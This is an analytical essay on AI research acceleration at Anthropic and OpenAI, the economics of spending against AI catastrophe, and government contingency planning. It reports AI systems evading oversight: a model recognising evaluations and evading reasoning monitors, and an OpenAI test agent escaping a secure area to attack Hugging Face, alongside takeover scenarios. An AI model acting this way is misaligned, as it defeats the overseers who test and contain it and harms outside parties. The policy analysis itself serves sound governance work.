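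METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would block further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. The staff polls give a small reason for doubt, because if employees really were 12 times as productive while the company moved at only twice its old pace, something other than their labour would have to be limiting it. This reason disappears if the polls exaggerate as much as METR suspects.

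### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond to dangerous capabilities. The threshold is a dramatic acceleration of research, roughly two years of progress in one.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

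METR criticized that report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main study. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's opinion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

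Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR announced a doubling. Both findings can be true because METR's doubling refers to the total speed-up, while the card's finding covers only the part attributable to AI. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the total speed-up has to reach 2.25 times before AI's own contribution reaches two. METR's central figures put Anthropic's total speed-up below 2.25 times.

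Cotra nevertheless thought, from her reading of the study and the policy, that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether she is right depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes, and on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Better data might not settle even the simpler question of whether total progress has doubled. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, read loosely as a probability distribution, implies a roughly 40% to 50% chance that the true ratio is above two. With that much uncertainty, a company could honestly report "not yet" for months, though "perhaps already" would be nearly as honest. If the threshold is meant to give early warning, Anthropic would do better to act when a doubling becomes plausible than to wait until it is the best estimate.

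### Anthropic's response

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to specify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic and where the company stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures.

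His argument about the roadmap is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could give everyone less time to prepare. But the same argument would justify more secrecy as the acceleration became more dangerous, which is when governments would most need to know about it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in what investors learned, though it is unclear whether a finding of rapid acceleration would attract or worry them.

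Others could check the evidence without publication. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without giving it to competitors. A second group of evaluators with the same access could also analyse the data separately. If they reached a similar figure, outsiders would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

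### OpenAI's rating for self-improvement

Twelve days after METR's study appeared, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses them for self-improvement as well as for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's decision that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. High is the level below Critical, which both models reached for cybersecurity.

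Astra is the first model rated High that OpenAI has deployed externally, so an unreleased model could have reached that level earlier. The rating is hard to compare with METR's result because it classifies what a model can do, not how much faster OpenAI is working. It supports METR's general conclusion that AI has become useful for AI research, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so future ratings of this kind could be less reliable even if OpenAI publishes every score.

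### Warning from evidence that outsiders cannot see

Private evidence also reaches the public late. METR thinks that Anthropic's models may have crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, but it did not publish this until 5 November. At 1.9 times the old pace, those 16 weeks saw as much progress as about seven months had before. A government whose emergency plan depended on published findings would have started at least that far behind.

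Public benchmarks can provide a partial check, because Anthropic will presumably release models at least as capable as the ones METR saw. In Thomas's illustration, an index that had been gaining 15 points a year would gain 7.5 in six months at the old rate and about 14 at the new rate METR estimates. If Anthropic's public models gain points at the faster rate throughout 2027, a single jump will be an unlikely explanation. Outsiders could then confirm the acceleration, but they would still not know how much of it came from AI. By then, Anthropic would probably also have newer models that they had not seen.

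## How much to spend on a small chance of catastrophe

A government that accepts some chance of an AI catastrophe has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many models of an intelligence explosion, approached this question the way regulators approach road safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he counts only people alive today and concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. His method is simple and widely used, but his largest figures appear to contain a mistake.

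### The price of a small risk

American government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Halving the risk would be worth $50,000. Spread over ten years, $100,000 is about 12% of GDP per person each year, and over twenty years it is about 6%.

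Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that people have made sacrifices of this size for a smaller risk than many experts expect from AI, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

### Jones's model

In the model, society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety every year for *T* years and consumes the rest. It then faces a single risk of extinction:

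risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^(*sT*)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, with ξ at 0.5 and *T* at ten years. Spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it halves the removable part and leaves a total risk of 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP would halve what remains of the removable part.

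The best share to spend on safety is the one at which another dollar of safety spending does as much good as another dollar of consumption. Returns to safety spending diminish, and people value their remaining consumption more as they give it up, so the best share is well below 100% even when the stakes are high.

| Case | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
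| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as everyone alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend is lower when spending is less effective, because each dollar achieves less, and also when it is very effective, because society can then remove most of the risk cheaply. Spending is not worthwhile at all if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

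Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities that a real programme would be worthwhile.

The shares also look too high for the value of life that Jones assumes. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life ten times too valuable relative to the spending.

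If the units matched, the best spending share of 15.8% would apply to a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk, and the 8.3% share would apply to a 5% risk. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, no spending would be worthwhile for a risk below about 2.4%.

Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending 1% of GDP a year can be justified, also appears in the abstract of the published chapter. A simpler test partly supports it. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. Under his baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.033 points. But nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, and the first projects could easily be two or three times as effective as he assumes.

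### The dismal theorem

Some economists doubt that this kind of calculation can handle catastrophes at all. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) proved that the expected benefit of protecting against a catastrophe can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

In the theorem, losses follow a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. The true curve might be wider than the data suggest. Allowing for this produces a distribution with a "fat tail", on which the probability of an extreme loss falls much more slowly as the loss grows. Much of the danger then comes from the chance that the model is wrong, as with the estimate that AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely.

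The expected harm is finite only if the probability of worse outcomes falls fast enough to offset the growing harm. Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption does 100 times as much harm as the last. If each is 1,000 times less likely than the last, it adds a tenth as much to the expected harm, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total has no limit.

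Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the value people place on the survival of civilisation. But the answer depends heavily on that value. In his example, survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, and people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If survival is worth only 100 years, roughly the usual value of a single life, the same formula gives 33%.

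Weitzman was writing about climate change, which he considered more worrying than the other catastrophes he listed, including "runaway computer systems". His theorem arguably fits AI at least as well, because there is even less data on what a superintelligent system would do.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He pointed out that a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−20. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed the criticisms of the theorem and found this objection to unlimited losses convincing, but thought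 the objections to fat tails could be answered. Even if society rejects infinite losses, it still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be.

Jones's model always has a finite answer because the most people can lose from extinction is the rest of their lives, and fat tails cannot make that loss larger. His results are still sensitive to the value placed on survival, since counting future people nearly doubles the optimal share of GDP to spend in his baseline.

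### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger is honest, so the stranger promises him a quintillion times what is in the wallet. Someone who maximised expected value would hand it over, and the stranger could overcome any further doubt by promising more.

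Estimates of AI risk are much larger than that. Even the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Few patients would ignore that chance of dying in an operation. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $38,000 per person.

The chance that a particular project prevents a catastrophe is much smaller. A $1 billion programme costs about $3 per American, so it breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by 3 in 10 million. That is still an ordinary calculation, equivalent to preventing about 100 expected deaths at $10 million each. A road-safety agency can count deaths before and after it changes a rule, but nobody can check whether an AI programme has lowered the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million. Supporters could claim such a small effect for almost any project,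 which is a milder version of the stranger's trick.

The mugging becomes a more serious problem when future people are counted. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, lowering its probability by one in a trillion would be worth as much as saving 10,000 lives. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is enough reason to believe in God. Jones's baseline avoids the problem by ignoring future generations. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic policies, so it matters a great deal whether the 1% estimate is accurate.

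### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can know the probability of extinction caused by AI. Forecasters usually justify a probability with past frequencies, a reliable theory or their own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here. No past event is similar enough to provide a frequency. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using well-understood physics, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

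Track records don't work for judging forecasts of very small probabilities because scoring rules barely penalize errors in them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

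They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify it, and that a forecaster's intuition is not enough. They would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied that probabilities for rare and unique events can still be useful for policy alongside other methods such as scenario planning. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

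A government that declines to put a number on the risk must still decide how much to spend, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is low or the available projects are ineffective. It can work out how high the risk would have to be for a given policy to be worth its cost. With matching units and Jones's baseline effectiveness, that threshold is about 2.4%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below it and the AI experts' 3% is above it, before adjusting for the much longer period they cover. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the estimates cannot settle whether to spend on that scale. But a programme ten times as effective per dollar would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.24%, which is below both medians. Better evidence about which projects work may therefore be more useful than another survey of extinction probabilities.

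### False alarms and lost benefits

If AI turns out to be safe, money spent on preventing a catastrophe will have achieved little. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would mean a loss of $8,500 a person. Expected-value calculations already account for the chance that AI is safe. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2% and a 50% chance that it is zero, the average risk is 1%, which justifies the same spending as a known 1% risk.

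Delaying AI could cost much more, because people would also lose its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ, a number that represents how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income is equally valuable, but when it is 2 or 3, people who are already rich gain much less from each doubling.

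| γ | Highest acceptable risk | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives raise it far more. In the model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people care about their total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of human extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table shows.

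The same figures give a rough cost of delaying AI. If AI would immediately halve the death rate, each year of waiting would expose people to an extra 0.5% chance of death, and avoiding that risk is worth about $50,000 a person. Leaving aside lost income, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. The real threshold is probably lower, because new cures would take time to reach patients and most of the people they saved would be old, with fewer years left than the average victim of extinction.

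The table compares using AI now with never using it, but a government could also wait while researchers make it safer. Jones suggests that it may be best to wait until further research can no longer lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to pauses of different lengths. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was optimal in some cases.

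## Government contingency plans and scenario exercises

To decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, a government needs some idea of its probability. Emergency planners can often work with a rougher estimate. They choose a scenario, work out how it would affect hospitals, power supplies or public order, and decide who would respond. This approach suits AGI in one respect, since forecasters disagree by decades about when it might arrive. But planners also have to recognise when the emergency has begun, and a private company in another country may hold both the evidence and the means to stop it.

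### The UK National Risk Register

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scenarios.

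Officials then score each scenario's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2% to 1%, 3 means 1% to 5%, 4 means 5% to 25%, and 5 means above 25%. They estimate this chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

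The method requires only a probability band rather than a precise probability. The UK government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, so equipment bought for one emergency may help in another. A hospital can use its backup generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut the power.

Advanced AI has no scenario of its own in the register. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks in the 2026 edition. They include cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, a large digital failure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control over an AI system. The government treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. It classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately.

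In 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones said that AI was "barely mentioned" in that year's risk register, as Tech Monitor reported. In February 2026 another politician asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. Officials have therefore considered loss of control, but the register written for local emergency planners does not include it.

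The UK government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* largely sets probabilities aside because chronic risks are so widespread and long-lasting, and officials used scenarios and workshops instead. The entry on AI covers disinformation, cyber attacks, job losses and a possible arms race, but not superintelligence or loss of control. It also states that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. That would be an 8- to 16-fold increase each year, while Epoch AI estimates a four- to fivefold increase.

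AGI would be difficult to place on the register's grid. The next table applies the likelihood scores to forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made these forecasts in 2022, so they cover about eight years instead of five.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 1% (between 2 and 3) | 9% (score of 4) |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.0001% (score of 1) | 0.02% (score of 1) |

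Plotting AGI as a single point on the grid would hide the disagreement about it. The two estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 200, yet both get the lowest likelihood score. Impact scores stop at 5, so a disaster that killed many thousands of people would score the same as one that killed everybody. Excluding very unlikely extremes may be sensible for floods, but for AI it excludes much of what people are worried about.

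Because of the time window, a risk that planners expect in ten years also gets a low score today, even if preparing for it would take eight. Whether AI is an acute or a chronic risk depends on how fast it develops. Job losses spread over twenty years would be chronic, but a takeoff lasting months would be the kind of sudden emergency the register is meant to cover.

### RAND's case for planning without a date

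In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues argue that officials should use AGI forecasts as scenarios to plan against. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing how likely it is. By the same reasoning, officials should plan for an early arrival of AGI if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and is something the government is unprepared for.

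A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 and governments started preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid for technical staff and ways of testing AI sooner than they needed to, but both would be useful anyway.

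Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, block useful defensive tools and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Officials may underestimate these harms because they are spread out and hard to measure. Taken to extremes, the comparison could also justify almost any amount of safety spending, the problem Pascal's mugging illustrates.

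They propose starting with measures that help on any timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. After that, timing depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, because one that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can respond to measured changes in employment, but only if governments have already built the systems to deliver it.

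Sarma and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having little practical importance. They themselves warn that many preparations would not be ready on the shortest timelines, and three more years could be enough to finish some of them.

They propose observable triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and people dispute their meaning when the time comes. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

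That history could support the opposite conclusion. If governments did little because nobody had committed them to act, leaving the response open again may have the same result.

Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND study, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This is in tension with the study's recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It is also a reason to check the study's figures, and the main survey results match those AI Impacts published.

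The benchmark results are less consistent. One chapter cites scores of roughly 85% and 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as evidence of rapid progress, but a table in the next chapter lists leading models as far below expert level on the same test. Some of the forecasts are also outdated, such as Kokotajlo's move to a later date, which he has since reversed.

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the US Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and propose how the department should adopt and govern it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, about thirteen months after the act became law. Sarma and colleagues consider even annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities emerge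 in the late 2020s. The committee's work also concerns the armed forces, so it does not replace a civilian emergency plan.

### The Canadian scenario exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties:

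- how fast AI capabilities grow (five possibilities)
- whether people can reliably control the systems (two)
- how many developers are at the frontier (three).

These give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five for the year 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than today's | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
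| Precarious Precipice | Very capable, but short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between the powers that own them | Agreements to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperation to make it serve humanity |
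| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperation to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments usually neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and officials hope for this. Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but this share is not an estimate of its probability.

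Using a deliberately low figure, they argue that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%. On the British scale, 5% over five years is at the bottom of the same band as the unknown-pathogen pandemic. However, the register scores harmful events, and the 5% is the chance that AGI arrives, not that it causes harm. If one arrival in ten led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5%, which is two bands lower. AGI would still be a serious risk on the grid, but it would rank below the pandemic in likelihood.

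The recommendations include limiting AI that could help attackers design biological or cyber weapons, restricting automation in areas such as nuclear launch, and preventing any one company head or political leader from taking control of a powerful system. The most ambitious recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that avoiding the worst risks would probably require cooperation between all the governments with authority over the leading companies. They suggest that if the United States and China are unwilling, other countries could draft agreements for those two to join later.

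The organisers left out a scenario in which AI improves quickly and cannot be controlled but falls short of superintelligence, reasoning that less capable systems would be easier to control. Something close to this happened in July 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how an agent that OpenAI was testing got out of a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Precarious Precipice scenario does mention agents escaping control, but only as one danger in a world where most AI is reliable.

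### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

A workshop can prepare people only for events that somebody in the room has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in analysing AI risk, because nobody can give a probability to a harm that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would start again.

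The model for this is American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specify the wind so each insurer can work out which customers the cloud would reach.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard formula in insurance:

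*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. Suppose AI incidents have happened twice a year and cost $5 million each. An analyst who used only this record would expect losses of $10 million a year. Now suppose that the writers describe an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that would cost $20 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1% chance each year. Expected losses rise to $210 million, nearly all of it from an event that has never occurred.

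Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks only by past experience. Writing a scenario for a previously unimagined event lets underwriters put a price on it. The process can also reassure people if an underwriter finds that a frightening scenario depends on many unlikely steps. Keeping the underwriters independent of the scenario writers should help, since people who have just written a vivid story may overestimate its likelihood.

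However, the terrorism precedent supports only half of the proposal. The Atlanta exercise requires insurers to estimate their losses from the bomb, but not its likelihood. They can calculate those losses from property values and knowledge of how dust spreads. Underwriters would have no better data than anyone else on the probability that an AI system evades its developers.

A detailed scenario is also hard to price, because the chance of that exact bomb exploding on that corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero. Underwriters would have to price all similar attacks together, and someone would have to decide which attacks count as similar.

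### Proposals to monitor and slow AI research

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* focuses on one scenario. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, they signed in a personal capacity.

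Hinton and his co-authors treat an intelligence explosion as uncertain. Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. But hardware shortages, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an explosion. They want governments to prepare because there might be little time to intervene once an explosion began.

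Infocom describes proposals to place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Governments could also limit how quickly capabilities increase, monitor risky experiments, and have the power to stop them. International agreements on the pace of progress would include ways to verify compliance, so that a country could slow down without fearing that others had carried on. Contingency plans would cover serious cyber or biological incidents, disruption to employment, international instability and loss of control.

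Forethought lists similar options, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at particular capability levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement.

A speed limit on AI progress works only if people agree how to measure that progress. Suppose governments capped improvement at 20 index points a year. Epoch AI's public index has recently risen by about 16 points a year, so the industry would comply. But if Anthropic's own version of the index were rising by 28.5 points a year, as in the earlier illustration of METR's estimate, Anthropic would be well over the limit. Each company would have a reason to argue for an index on which its models improved slowly, and perhaps to withhold a model's score until the following year.

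*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments should prioritize controlling what AI systems know and can do, such as which tools they can use, over limiting their capability. Its reasoning is that disruptive discoveries depend on experiments, which take time however intelligent the researcher is. This is partly compatible with the September paper, which also recommends isolated environments for AI research. But the approach depends on the restrictions holding, and the attack on Hugging Face began when an agent escaped from a secure area.

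Fear of falling behind is another obstacle. Ahmed reports that more than 125 British lawmakers support a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign, also wants heavy investment in British AI, because the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. Sarma and colleagues likewise want the United States to keep its lead. A government can pursue both safety and leadership for a while, but a speed limit would force it to choose between them unless its rivals accepted one too.

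### Noticing a trigger and acting on it

By late 2026, RAND's trigger of AI doing more than half of AI research had been met or nearly met, depending on the measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. On a stricter measure that Infocom cites, Anthropic's systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only general supervision, up from 1% in March. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027. "Substantially automated" could describe either measure, so a plan that used those words would leave officials arguing about whether the trigger had been met.

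RAND's other trigger, AI that can complete a two-week software project, is hard to observe. Such a project takes a person about 80 hours, but METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. AI could therefore pass the threshold without any public test showing it.

Companies have better information, but they can miss things, and people can disagree about what the information means. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold of a doubled research pace. Ahmed writes that OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that its agent had left the test area, and by then the FBI already knew about the attack.

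The company training a model can respond fastest, since it can stop the training run. Its home government could order it to stop if the law allowed. Members of the US Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these apply in the UK and could not halt a training run in California.

Even within one government, responsibility can be unclear. In February 2026, a politician asked how departments would coordinate their preparations for a loss of control over AI. In his reply, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but did not name anyone who would take charge.

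The faster AI research moves, the more progress happens before a government can respond. Suppose a company reports to the government every three months, officials need a month to interpret the report, and ministers take two months to decide. A change that began just after one report could then go six months without a response. If AI research were moving at twice its old pace, those six months would contain what used to be a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, which *AI 2027* imagines for mid-2027, they would contain five years of it.

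Continuous reporting could save up to three of the six months. Ministers could save more by agreeing in advance on some automatic steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. For example, crossing a threshold could immediately trigger outside audits and daily reports, while ministers would still decide whether to order a pause. RAND's objection to trip wires applies less to such steps, because auditors can start investigating before anyone has settled what crossing the threshold means.
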